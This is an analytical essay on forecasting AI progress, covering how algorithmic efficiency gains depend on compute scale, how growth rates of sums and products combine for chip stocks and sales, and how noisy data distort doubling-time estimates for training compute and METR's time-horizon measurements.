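Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. A little algebra explains why. Suppose the loss, less the part that no model can remove, falls as a·C^(−p) for LSTMs and b·C^(−q) for Transformers, with q larger than p. To match a Transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(q/p). The efficiency gain is the ratio of the two amounts, so

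gain ∝ C^(q/p − 1)

Because the exponent is positive, the gain rises whenever developers use more compute, even if nobody invents anything. In the experiments, the gap was 7.9× at an easy loss target and 29× at a harder one. It was about 77× at 2017 compute levels.

Gundlach and colleagues had to extrapolate to estimate gains at the compute budgets of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. They attribute a gain of 352× to the switch from LSTMs to early Transformers, and another 3.7× to the 2022 "Chinchilla" finding that developers should increase training data in step with model size. All the other improvements they counted contribute only 2.6×, for a combined gain of 3,360×. The first two gains both grow with scale, and together they account for 88% of the combined gain when measured logarithmically. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the combined gain may be only about 20×, less than the 32× expected from ten years of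 Moore's law.

For comparison, the 2024 study by Ho and colleagues implies a total gain of 22,000× between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues compare that study's rate of 2.83× a year with their own 2.1×, but the two rates cover different numbers of years. Efficiency takes 9.6 years to reach 22,000× at 2.83× a year, and almost eleven to reach 3,360× at 2.1×. Spread over eleven years, the 22,000× total is 2.5× a year. The doubling times are then about 9 and 11 months, closer than the published rates imply.

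Scale dependence also means that the rate of algorithmic progress depends on the model used as the baseline. Suppose that every year a developer trains a mixture-of-experts Transformer, which uses only part of its network for each piece of text. Only the compute changes, growing 4.1× a year. The model's efficiency relative to an LSTM then grows 63% a year, but the model stays twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so there is no progress relative to that baseline.

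| Baseline | Growth in efficiency | Growth in effective compute | Doubling time of effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 1.63× a year | 6.7× a year | 4.4 months |
| Ordinary Transformer | none | 4.1× a year | 5.9 months |

Both rows are correct, but the extra growth in the LSTM row comes entirely from compute. The two growth rates imply an elasticity of about 0.35, since 4.1^0.35 is roughly 1.63. If compute grew only 2× a year, measured efficiency would grow about 27% instead of 63%, and if compute stopped growing, efficiency would too. A forecaster who treated the 63% on a chart as an independent factor would miss this dependence on compute.

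The study's main weakness is how far it extrapolates. Its largest models had fewer than 30 million parameters, and Ho notes that the conclusions extend about five orders of magnitude beyond the experiments. A small error in p or q becomes a large one over that distance. The study also ran no experiments on training data, which Ho thinks may account for most of the progress. He adds that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and that better data explains this more easily than scale does.

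Other evidence suggests that small models have gained more than the study implies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the time needed to train a model to the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or 2.5× a year. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the switch from LSTMs cannot explain the drop. But part of the 700× may come from several techniques, such as Flash Attention, that make training faster without reducing the FLOP required.

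### When compute also improves the algorithms

Algorithms can depend on compute for another reason, which is that researchers need compute to test ideas. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built this into a model of METR's time horizon. The time horizon depends on effective compute, so its growth rate is

g(horizon) = γ · [g(training compute) + g(algorithms)]

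where γ is the elasticity of the time horizon with respect to training compute. So far this is the ordinary rule for combining factors. The difference is in how algorithms improve. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute used for experiments, the model assumes

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ

Dividing by A shows that algorithms grow at a rate proportional to E^λ / A^β. More experiments speed up progress, and past progress slows it down because ideas get harder to find. If E grows steadily, the ratio settles at a constant value. When A lags behind, the ratio rises and A speeds up, and when A runs ahead, the reverse happens. A constant ratio requires β·g(A) = λ·g(E), so algorithms grow λ/β times as fast as experimental compute. If training and experimental compute also grow at the same rate, then

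g(horizon) = γ · (1 + λ/β) · g(compute)

Growth in the time horizon is therefore proportional to growth in compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454 and take a value of about 0.95 for λ/β from earlier work on OpenAI. These values imply that the time horizon grows 0.89 times as fast as compute. That fits OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the time horizon and compute grew at nearly the same rate.

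But past data cannot show which account is right. As long as compute grows steadily, the trend is a straight line on a logarithmic chart whether algorithmic progress depends on compute or happens independently. The forecasts differ only when compute growth slows. The table starts with a time horizon that doubles every seven months and shows what happens under each account after that slowdown. The column for independent algorithmic progress assumes that it supplied 49% of past growth in effective compute, as in Whitfill and colleagues' model.

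| Growth rate of compute | Doubling time if algorithms are independent | Doubling time if compute drives algorithms | Doubling time if researchers also matter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 7 months | 7 months | 7 months |
| Halved | 9.4 months | 14 months | 12.7 months |
| Zero | 14.4 months | No growth | About 70 months |

The last column uses a variant in which algorithmic progress also depends on the number of human researchers. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that halving compute growth would then cut time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%, if OpenAI's staff kept growing 1.6× a year.

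They also applied the main model to OpenAI's own spending projections, under which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50% time horizon of one month then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the same milestone comes seven years later than the trend suggests. More distant milestones are delayed longer because more of the growth needed to reach them takes place after the slowdown.

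To test the model, Whitfill and colleagues looked at two families of language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members share the same methods but differ in training compute. If γ is constant, the time horizon should rise with compute along a straight line on logarithmic scales, with the same slope in both families. A shared slope explained 91% of the variation within the families, and 95% after adjusting for how efficiently the developers had divided compute between model size and data. The trend flattened somewhat at the top, which would make the delays longer. This test checks only whether γ is constant, not whether compute drives algorithmic progress, which is the assumption that separates the two forecasts.

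That assumption also rules out AI systems taking over AI research and speeding it up without more compute. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill, allow for this in their 2026 model. They estimate that each one-point gain on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to raise research productivity by at least 15% for progress to accelerate on its own. They roughly estimate that each point has actually raised it by 9% since coding agents launched, though the effect has been rising. So compute may still be the main limit, but a forecast to 2033 depends on it remaining so until then.

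### Gains that may not last

Multiplying yearly gains also assumes that each gain still applies years later. Hardware gains do, because a chip that does more computation per dollar helps with any training run. Algorithmic gains may help with only one kind of model. Suppose researchers cut the compute needed to train a translation model tenfold one year, a chess program the next year and an image classifier the year after. Multiplying these gains gives a thousandfold reduction, but the compute needed for each model has fallen only tenfold.

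Something similar may happen with language models. Strict filtering of training data helps a small model, but a larger model may need the data that the filter removes. Training examples aimed at a particular benchmark stop mattering once developers move on to harder benchmarks. Each of these gains is real when measured year by year, but multiplying them together overstates how much they help the latest models.

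The effect on a forecast can be large. Suppose that efficiency rises 3× a year, from a lasting 1.5× gain multiplied by a 2× gain that works only for that year's models. Each temporary gain replaces the previous one, so only the latest one counts. After five years the total gain is 1.5⁵ × 2, or about 15×, while compounding 3× a year gives 243×. The long-run doubling time is 20.5 months, rather than the 7.6 months implied by 3× a year.

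The reply to this argument is that most well-known improvements have lasted. Transformers still beat LSTMs, the Chinchilla finding still holds, and newer activation functions still beat older ones. Gundlach and colleagues' results support this for the two largest gains, which increase with scale instead of fading. The results offer less support for steady compounding, since everything else the team counted adds up to only 2.6×. A comparison in the paper that introduced Mamba, a rival to the Transformer, also suggests slow progress. It implies that an improved Transformer needed about a fifth as much compute as the 2017 original, a gain of 1.3× a year over six years. Neither comparison covers better training data, where temporary gains seem most likely.

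### When quantities add

Some totals are sums, not products. The world's AI computing power, for example, is the sum of what each company owns. If two quantities x and y add up to S, the growth rate of the total is

g(S) = (x/S) · g(x) + (y/S) · g(y)

The total's growth rate is an average of the two quantities' growth rates, weighted by each quantity's share of the total. The faster-growing quantity's share rises over time, so the average moves toward the faster rate.

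Suppose two fleets of chips start with equal computing power, and one doubles every 6 months while the other doubles every 24. They grow at 2 and 0.5 doublings a year. Their combined computing power at first grows at the average of the two rates, 1.25 doublings a year, which gives a doubling time of 9.6 months.

| Time | Fast fleet | Slow fleet | Fast fleet's share | Doublings per year | Doubling time of total |
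|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 50% | 1.25 | 9.6 months |
| 1 year | 4 | 1.4 | 74% | 1.61 | 7.5 months |
| 2 years | 16 | 2 | 89% | 1.83 | 6.5 months |
| 4 years | 256 | 4 | 98% | 1.98 | 6.1 months |

The total's growth rate rises even though each fleet's growth rate stays constant. The total therefore first doubles in about 8.6 months, rather than the 9.6 months implied by its initial growth rate. If the two quantities had been multiplied instead, their product would have doubled every 4.8 months throughout. Unlike a product, a sum never grows faster than its fastest-growing part.

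The weighted average also shows when a set of growth rates cannot all stay constant. To illustrate how the leading AI companies could take over the world's supply of computing power, Epoch AI supposes that Anthropic and OpenAI together have 20% of it and grow 4× a year while the world total grows 3×. Their share would double in about two and a half years and pass 80% within five. Everyone else's computing power would grow 2.75× in the first year, but that growth would have to fall to about 1.3× by the fifth year to keep the total growing 3×. If everyone else kept growing at 2.75×, growth in the total would rise to 3.4×, and the two companies' share after five years would be 62%. Epoch AI presents the case only as a naive illustration, but it shows how much the projected share depends on which of the three rates changes.

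### Installed and newly sold computing capacity

The stock of installed AI chips is also a sum, made up of the chips companies have added each year. If few chips retire, the stock's growth rate over a year is roughly that year's additions divided by the stock at the start of the year. This rate rises when additions grow faster than the stock and falls when they grow more slowly. The stock and the yearly additions have the same doubling time only after additions have grown at a steady rate for some time.

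AI chips have not had that long. Sales of new computing power grew about 6× in 2023 and have grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. After such a surge, the older stock is small compared with current sales, so the stock grows faster than sales. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock tripled in 2025, while newly installed computing power was 2.7 times the 2024 amount. By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold the equivalent of about 20 million Nvidia H100 chips in total.

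These figures are enough to reconstruct additions and stock for 2024 and 2025. The later rows in the table are based on the assumption that additions grow 2.5× a year.

| Year | Added (millions of H100-equivalents) | Stock at end of year | Growth of stock | Doubling time of stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4.9 | 6.7 | 3.9× | 6.2 months |
| 2025 | 13.3 | 20 | 3.0× | 7.6 months |
| 2026 | 33 | 53 | 2.7× | 8.5 months |
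| 2027 | 83 | 137 | 2.6× | 8.8 months |

The stock's doubling time gradually approaches that of additions, which is 9.1 months. Extending the stock's growth of 3× a year from 2025 would give 180 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2027, about a third more than the table shows. Growth in the real stock seems to be slowing, since Li found that it was 2.6× in the year to mid-2026.

The gap is larger for capacity to run AI agents. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза*, installed capacity grew 4.6× in that year, but the chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3× as much capacity as those sold a year earlier. Installed capacity was therefore doubling every 5.4 months, and the capacity added by new sales every 7 months. Unless sales start growing faster, growth in installed capacity has to slow.

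Published figures can make the two easy to confuse. In January 2026, Epoch AI reported that the total available computing capacity of AI chips had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling every 7 months. It based this trend on the computing power sold each quarter, although "total available" sounds like the stock. Epoch AI's October headline, a doubling every 9 months, also describes quarterly sales, as the word "new" before "capacity" makes clear. The two doubling times therefore differ because of the years they cover, with the January figure including the surge of 2023.

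Some of the chips sold are not yet running, and others have been retired. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the database behind these figures, aims to count chips after delivery, when they are ready for installation or use, and does not subtract retired ones. Retirements matter little while the stock grows this fast, but installation delays have a bigger effect on the level. If chips take one quarter to come online, about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. If they take two quarters, only 12 million were. A constant delay shifts the curve later without changing its long-run doubling time, while a shrinking delay temporarily raises measured growth. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, cut its installation time during 2025 from about three months to a matter of weeks. If the whole industry went from a one-quarter delay to none within a year, the computing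 power in use would gain an extra 25% that year, on top of the growth in sales.

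## How noisy data distort a doubling time

The rules for combining growth rates treat each rate as exact, but researchers estimate the rates from scattered data. When they convert a growth rate into a doubling time, an error of equal size on both sides of the rate becomes lopsided, and a large enough error leaves the doubling time with no upper limit. This is the reason for Sevilla's second complaint, that doubling times are very sensitive to noise.

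### From data points to a doubling time

The estimate starts from the straight line that a researcher fits to the logarithm of the data. With base-2 logarithms, the slope of the line, b, is in doublings per year. Because the points scatter around the line, a fresh set of data would give a slightly different slope, and the standard error (SE) measures the typical size of that difference. If s is the typical vertical distance of the points from the line, in doublings, and t̄ is the average of the dates t, then

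SE(b) = s / √(Σ(t − t̄)²)

The sum grows with the number of points and with their distance from the middle of the period, so a long record gives a precise slope. A 95% confidence interval, built so that 95% of such intervals would contain the true slope, extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of b. Inverting the slope gives the doubling time in months, T = 12/b.

Suppose the slope is 1.0 doublings a year, with a standard error of 0.2. The doubling time is then 12 months. The 95% interval for the slope runs from 0.61 to 1.39, and dividing 12 by each end gives doubling times of 19.7 and 8.6 months. This range extends 3.4 months below the estimate and 7.7 months above it.

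The range is lopsided because a given change in the growth rate affects the doubling time more when growth is slow. Going from 1.4 doublings a year to 1.2 lengthens the doubling time by 1.4 months, while an equal drop from 0.8 to 0.6 lengthens it by 5 months. In general, if the interval for the slope is b(1 − h) to b(1 + h), the doubling time ranges from T/(1 + h) to T/(1 − h), and the upper end is (1 + h)/(1 − h) times as far from T as the lower end. This ratio is 1.2 when h is 0.1, 2.3 when h is 0.39, as in the example, and 9 when h is 0.8.

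A common shortcut avoids the lopsided range by treating the curve 12/b as a straight line near the estimate. This first-order formula says that the doubling time has the same percentage error as the slope:

SE(T) ≈ T · SE(b) / b

The formula works well when the error is small. If the standard error is 5% of the slope, it gives a 95% range of 10.8 to 13.2 months, close to the exact range of 10.9 to 13.3. If the standard error is 20%, as in the example, the formula gives 7.3 to 16.7 months. Both ends are too low, the upper one by three months, so the range excludes some slow growth that the data allow.

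### When the data also allow no growth

The shortcut fails completely with noisier data. Suppose the slope is still 1.0 but its standard error is 0.6. The 95% interval for the slope runs from −0.18 to 2.18 doublings a year. At the fast end, the doubling time is 5.5 months. As the slope falls, the doubling time rises past 12 months, then 10 years, then a century, and becomes infinite when the slope is zero. Below zero the quantity shrinks, so the range continues as halving times, which start extremely long and fall to 68 months at the lower end of the interval.

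So the data allow any doubling time above 5.5 months, no change, or a slow decline. The first-order formula gives −2.1 to 26.1 months. Read literally, the lower end is a halving time of 2.1 months, a collapse that the data clearly rule out. The upper end excludes a doubling time of three years, which the data allow. This problem starts once the standard error exceeds 51% of the slope, because the slope's 95% interval then reaches zero.

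The median causes fewer problems. If a simulation draws thousands of slopes from the range of plausible values and all of them are positive, the half above 1.0 are the half with doubling times under 12 months, so the median doubling time is 12 months. The other percentiles also carry over, but in reverse order, so the 5th percentile of the slope gives the 95th percentile of the doubling time. With a standard error of 0.6, though, about 5% of the draws are negative. A program that sorts the doubling times as plain numbers will place these declines ahead of the fastest growth, which lowers the median to 11.2 months. Sorting the slopes before inverting them avoids the problem.

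The mean doubling time does not exist if the errors in the slope follow a normal distribution. Draws with slopes between 0.005 and 0.01 are about half as likely as draws with slopes between 0.01 and 0.02, but their doubling times are twice as long, so both groups add about the same amount to the average. There are infinitely many such groups between any positive slope and zero, so their contributions add up to infinity. The negative slopes add up to minus infinity in the same way. A computer simulation will still print a number, but with a standard error of 0.6 that number will vary widely from run to run, depending on which draw landed closest to zero. With a standard error of 0.2, draws near zero are so rare that a simulation would settle at about 12.5 months, slightly above the median.

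Statisticians have a general way to handle errors in ratios, named after Edgar Fieller. To find an interval for the ratio of A to B, Fieller's method tests every candidate value r. If r is the true ratio, then A − r·B should be zero apart from noise, so the interval keeps each r for which the difference is within 1.96 standard errors of zero. If the errors in A and B are independent, the condition is

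(A − r·B)² ≤ 1.96² · (SE(A)² + r² · SE(B)²)

When B is clearly different from zero, the values that pass form an ordinary interval. When it isn't, they can extend to infinity and continue from negative infinity. A doubling time is 1 divided by the slope, and 1 has no error, so the method reduces to inverting the two ends of the slope's interval. The strange range in the example, which starts at 5.5 months and continues through infinity to negative values, is therefore correct.

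Fieller's method is more useful when both numbers are uncertain, as when researchers compare growth before and after some date. According to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, on the blog thezvi, METR found in November 2026 that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of roughly 1.3 to 3. In a made-up example with an earlier rate of 1.0 ± 0.2 doublings a year and a later rate of 2.0 ± 0.2, Fieller's method gives a range of 1.3 to 3.4 for their ratio, while the first-order formula gives 1.1 to 2.9. If the earlier rate were 1.0 ± 0.6, the data would set no upper limit on the ratio.

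### Why short windows are so noisy

Large errors are common in AI forecasting because forecasters care most about recent growth, which provides few data points over a short time. With n evenly spaced points across a window of L years, the sum in the standard error formula is about n·L²/12. If models keep coming out at the same pace, halving the window halves n and cuts L² to a quarter. The sum falls to an eighth, so the standard error rises by a factor of √8, or about 2.8. Having fewer points accounts for a factor of 1.4, and the shorter window accounts for the other factor of 2.

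The table assumes four models a year, a fitted slope of exactly one doubling a year, and a scatter of one doubling, so models typically lie a factor of two above or below the line.

| Window | Models | Standard error (doublings per year) | 95% range of doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 32 | 0.08 | 10.4 to 14.1 months |
| 4 years | 16 | 0.22 | 8.4 to 20.9 months |
| 2 years | 8 | 0.62 | 5.4 months to no growth, or halving in 57 months or more |
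| 1 year | 4 | 1.79 | 2.7 months to no growth, or halving in 4.8 months or more |

The four-year and two-year windows roughly match the two worked examples, so halving a record is enough to turn a usable doubling time into one with no upper limit. The table also understates the uncertainty for short windows, because it assumes the scatter is known. Estimating the scatter from the same data raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.45 with eight points and to 4.3 with four.

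Forecasters still often estimate doubling times from short windows. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time of METR's time horizon at around 135 days for 2025, 185 days for 2024 and 210 days historically, or 2.7, 2.0 and 1.7 doublings a year. The rates for 2024 and 2025 differ by 0.7 doublings a year, but the estimate for a year with four models would have a standard error of 0.9, even with half the scatter assumed in the table. Two single-year figures could not establish a speed-up, though it may well be real, and METR's later estimates also show faster growth.

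### Ranges for compute and algorithms

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated the growth of training compute twice from the same database, once over fourteen years and once over the 27 months since its previous analysis. It fitted a straight line to the logarithm of compute and found the intervals with a bootstrap. A bootstrap refits the line to many new datasets (1,000 in Epoch AI's comparison of growth models), each drawn at random from the original with repeats allowed, and the spread of the slopes gives the interval. The table adds a third estimate, for OpenAI's main GPT models only.

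| Models | Yearly multiple (90% interval) | Doublings per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable models, 2010 to May 2024 | 4.1 (3.7–4.6) | 2.04 (1.89–2.20) | 5.9 months (5.5–6.4) |
| Notable models, February 2022 to May 2024 | 4.4 (1.5–11.8) | 2.14 (0.58–3.56) | 5.6 months (3.4–20.5) |
| Five main GPT models | 10.9 (4.0–62.6) | 3.45 (2.00–5.97) | 3.5 months (2.0–6.0) |

The recent estimate agrees closely with the long-run one, and Epoch AI took this as a sign that the trend had held. But the agreement is weak evidence, because the recent window is too short to rule out large changes in the growth rate. Its interval includes both growth of 1.5× a year, close to the pace of Moore's law, and growth of almost 12×. Measured in doublings per year, the interval is about 9.5 times as wide as the long-run one. The window is less than a sixth as long, so by the rule above the interval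 would be 16 times as wide if models had come out at a constant pace. It is presumably narrower than that because the database has more models per year in the recent period.

In doublings per year, the recent interval is nearly symmetric, extending 1.6 below the estimate and 1.4 above. As a doubling time, it extends 2.2 months toward faster growth and 14.9 months toward slower growth. As a yearly multiple, it extends 7.4 toward faster growth and only 2.9 toward slower growth. The same data can therefore make readers worry about stagnation if they see only the doubling times, or about explosive growth if they see only the multiples.

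Inverting a growth rate to get a doubling time can also hide noise. The GPT estimate is the least precise of the three in doublings per year, and Epoch AI calls the trend incredibly noisy. Yet the range of its doubling times is only 4 months wide, compared with 17 months for the recent notable models, because its growth rates are so high that even large differences between them change the doubling time by only a few months.

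The same 2024 analysis shows how noisy data can produce doubling times like those Sevilla described, which "spanned from days to years". Epoch AI tried fitting trends whose growth rate could change once, at the date that best fit the data. For notable language models since 2017, the estimated growth after the change was 6.5× a year (90% interval 1.49× to 11,223×), which is a doubling time of 4.5 months (27 days to 21 months). Sevilla made his remark a year earlier about other figures, but they probably arose in a similar way. The date of the change was also very uncertain. In some bootstrap samples it fell as late as November 2023, which left about six months of data to estimate the slope. Over such a short period, a few large models at the end can make growth look almost vertical.

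The arithmetic is correct, though the two ends of the range are so far apart as doubling times that a reader might naturally suspect an error. A doubling time of 27 days is 13.5 doublings a year, and one of 21 months is 0.58. On a chart of growth rates, these would be the ends of one wide error bar, with most of its length on the fast side of the estimate.

Erdil and Besiroglu's 2022 study for Epoch AI used about a hundred systems to estimate that the efficiency of computer vision algorithms doubles every nine months. This estimate has a similarly wide 95% interval of 4 to 25 months. Over five years, doubling every nine months implies a 100-fold gain in efficiency, while doubling every 4 months implies almost 33,000-fold and every 25 months implies 5-fold. The older estimate of 16 months for the same field lies within the interval, so the study did not show that the older figure was wrong.

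Erdil and Besiroglu objected that the older estimate depended on which score newer systems had to match. Early systems can reach an easy score with a bit more compute, so algorithms seem to have contributed little, but they might need almost unlimited compute to reach a hard score, in which case algorithms seem to account for nearly all the progress. They found that the choice of score could change the estimated pace by a factor of around ten. A standard error calculated for a single score would not reflect this variation.

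### METR's estimates by start date

METR's time horizon has a shorter but smoother record than training compute. In January 2026, METR published Time Horizon 1.1, which expanded its task suite from 170 to 228 tasks and re-tested 14 models. The table compares doubling times from the original and expanded suites, with 95% intervals where METR gave them.

| Models released | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
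|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 195.8 days (162–223) | 196.5 days |
| Since 2023 | 165.3 days (129–211) | 130.8 days (107–161) |
| Since 2024 | 108.9 days | 88.6 days |

The first row hardly changes between versions partly because the two estimates share data. METR did not re-test any model from before 2023, so the 196.5-day estimate is based on new measurements and the old ones for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

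The choice of start date changes the doubling time by more than the published margin of error. Within Time Horizon 1.1, the doubling time falls from 196.5 days to 88.6 as the start moves from 2019 to 2024. That is a rise from 1.9 to 4.1 doublings a year, and both figures fall outside the interval of 2.3 to 3.4 for models since 2023. METR gave no interval for the estimates since 2024, which cover the shortest period and are probably the least certain. When METR first suggested in 2025 that the time horizon had begun to double every three to five months, it had only six data points, according to *METR Time Horizons*. The later figures of 89 and 109 days are close to the fast end of that range. Even precise measurements of each slope would not establish whether the trend has changed for the long term.

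Inverting the growth rate does little to distort the doubling time of 130.8 days. The standard error is about 10% of the growth rate, so the interval extends 24 days below the estimate and 30 above it. The more serious problem is that the interval doesn't account for how the estimate might change with a different kind of task, a different selection of models or a different start date. METR bootstrapped over families of similar tasks, then over tasks, then over individual attempts, so the interval shows only how much the doubling time might change if METR drew a new set of tasks of the same kind.

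The switch to the new suite shows how much the tasks can matter. The new doubling time since 2023 is 131 days, only just above the old interval's lower end of 129. An entirely new set of tasks could easily produce a shift of that size, but most of the tasks were the same in both versions, so the expected difference was smaller than METR's intervals implied. METR thinks that the new tasks have a slightly different mix of difficulty and follow a slightly different trend.

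Two models illustrate how this made the trend line steeper. On the original suite, an early version of GPT-4 had a time horizon of 5.4 minutes and GPT-5 had one of 138 minutes. On the new suite, GPT-4's horizon fell to 3.5 minutes and GPT-5's rose to 214. In the 29 months between the two releases, the horizon doubled 4.7 times on the old suite (once every 6.2 months) and 5.9 times on the new one (once every 4.9 months). All four measurements fall within the error ranges that METR had published for the individual models.

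### Errors that shift the trend and errors that tilt it

An error that multiplies every model's time horizon by the same number moves the fitted line up or down but doesn't change its slope. The doubling time changes only if the error differs between old and new models. So a doubling time can be fairly reliable even when the time horizons themselves are uncertain.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of noise in the human completion times. METR treats each task's human time as exact, though it often comes from a few people or an expert's guess. Including the uncertainty widened the intervals for the time horizons by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3. The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10%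 in every version of the analysis. One untested possibility is that METR's more skilled workers took on the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for long tasks too short compared with those for short tasks. That would distort the scale unevenly and could change the doubling time.

Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found almost the same doubling time with a different method. METR first estimates each AI model's time horizon and then fits a line to the results. Moss estimated everything together in one Bayesian model, which allowed tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. The doubling time was 4.3 months, or 131 days, with a 95% credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months. (A credible interval contains the true value with the stated probability, if the model and its starting assumptions are right.) Moss warns that the interval is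 too narrow because the Bayesian model treats the human times as exact. The model also assumes steady exponential growth, but curves with a changing growth rate fit the same data about as well.

The difference in method had a far bigger effect on the level of the horizons. Moss distinguished the 80% horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, for a task of typical difficulty from that for a task picked at random. Some tasks are much harder than others of their length, so the random-task horizon was less than a tenth as long. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it was 0.8 minutes instead of 21. If horizons double steadily, such a gap only delays each milestone. In this case, it delays an 80% horizon of one month by 20 months. A statistician who works with METR replied that his own similar statistical model gave 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's for recent AI models. The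 two Bayesian analyses therefore disagree widely about the level.

Errors that affect only the newest models change the slope. In a March 2026 note for METR, Alex Barry examined how METR's choices in analysing the data affect the time horizons.

| Source of error | Possible effect on 50% time horizons | Included in the published intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks are in the suite | Often a factor of 2 in either direction | Yes |
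| Shape of the curve relating success to task length | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Leaving out tasks that are public | 40% lower for Claude Opus 4.6, usually within 5–10% for others | No |
| Noise in task lengths | About 30% lower for frontier models, but anywhere from 0% to 60% | No |

Barry found that most of the reasonable alternatives lower the time horizons of recent models but generally keep them within METR's very wide intervals. Lowering only the recent horizons lengthens the doubling time, and the effect is larger when the trend covers a shorter period. Suppose a correction cuts the latest model's horizon by 35%, or 0.62 of a doubling, and leaves the earliest model's unchanged. If the two models are three years apart and the original doubling time is 131 days, the corrected doubling time is 142 days. If they are one year apart, it is 169 days.

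The choice of curve has a large effect on the estimated time horizon because models sometimes fail very easy tasks. METR's standard curve predicts almost certain success on these tasks, so a few failures make the best fit flatter. For the strongest models, the flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When Barry changed Claude Opus 4.6's record to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its estimated time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the changed record was better than the real one.

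Noise in the task lengths matters most for the longest tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of single human attempts come within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. Many of the tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore probably shorter than recorded, which inflates the horizons of models that can solve them. Capping all task lengths at eight hours lowered recent horizons by only 10–15%, so these overestimates cannot explain most of the recent growth.

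The scale may also be uneven in the middle. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Nguyen and Fithian (2026) fitted a flexible curve linking human time to difficulty for AI across METR's 228 tasks. The curve was close to a straight line except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are 3.3 doublings. They do not dispute the exponential trend, but on their reading a doubling between 2 and 30 minutes represents a smaller gain in ability than a doubling elsewhere, and a trend that starts in 2023 begins in that range.

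### Measurements above 16 hours

By spring 2026, the newest models had reached the upper end of METR's task suite. A time horizon is easiest to measure when a model solves some tasks and fails at longer ones, but the suite had no tasks longer than about 30 hours. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). The ends of that interval are 3.7 doublings apart, so at 131 days per doubling, the uncertainty about this one model is equivalent to 16 months of progress.

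METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could change Claude Opus 4.6's estimate of around 14.5 hours to something like 8 or 20. The difference between 8 and 20 hours is 1.3 doublings, or almost six months of progress. This estimate also had one of the strongest effects on the slope because it was the latest point on the chart.

The warning about readings above 16 hours, which METR added to its chart in May 2026, applies to doubling times too. A trend fitted to those readings depends heavily on the curve's shape where very few tasks constrain it. Leaving them out cuts off the most recent part of the window, which forecasters most want to see.

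Longer tasks should help, and METR's November 2026 update added tasks that would take people far longer to finish, as Newsroom America noted in *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But it is hard to measure how long people take on such tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Lee calculates that one person's attempt at a 160-hour task would cost METR at least $8,000.

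### Choosing the models and the measure

Compute trends depend on similar choices, even though compute is a physical quantity. In 2022, Epoch AI counted a model as "frontier" if its compute was far enough above the average for its time. By 2024 it preferred to count the ten largest models at any given time. On the same data, the older definition gives growth of 3.7× a year and the newer one 5.3×, which are doubling times of 6.4 and 5.0 months. The 90% intervals, 6.0–6.8 months and 4.8–5.2 months, do not overlap. Each interval fairly reflects the noise under one definition but leaves out the uncertainty from choosing between definitions.

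A couple of unusual models can change a doubling time as much as a different definition can. Epoch AI found that frontier compute had grown 4.2× a year since about 2018 (interval 3.6× to 4.9×), after leaving out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two Go-playing programs that used huge amounts of compute to simulate games. Including them lowers the estimated growth after the slowdown to 3.3× a year and lengthens the doubling time from 5.8 months to 7.0, because two early points far above the trend line make growth look faster before them and slower afterwards.

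Researchers can check for such effects by leaving out one model at a time. *Think Fast* (2026), which measures time horizons for models that answer without first writing out their reasoning, reports a doubling time of 373 days with an interval of 167 to 691. Removing GPT-3.5 substantially lengthens the doubling time and widens the interval, which still includes the original estimate. Using only tasks that had actual human solving times also lengthens the doubling time.

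Replacing the whole set of tasks sometimes makes little difference to the doubling time. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, inspired by METR's work but based on a different benchmark, found a doubling time of 4.8 months, with a 95% interval of 3.8 to 5.8 that overlaps with METR's result for models since 2023. Its time horizons were much longer, at about 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 compared with METR's 12. This is further evidence that estimates of the doubling time are more reliable than estimates of the time horizons themselves, at least for tasks of this general kind.

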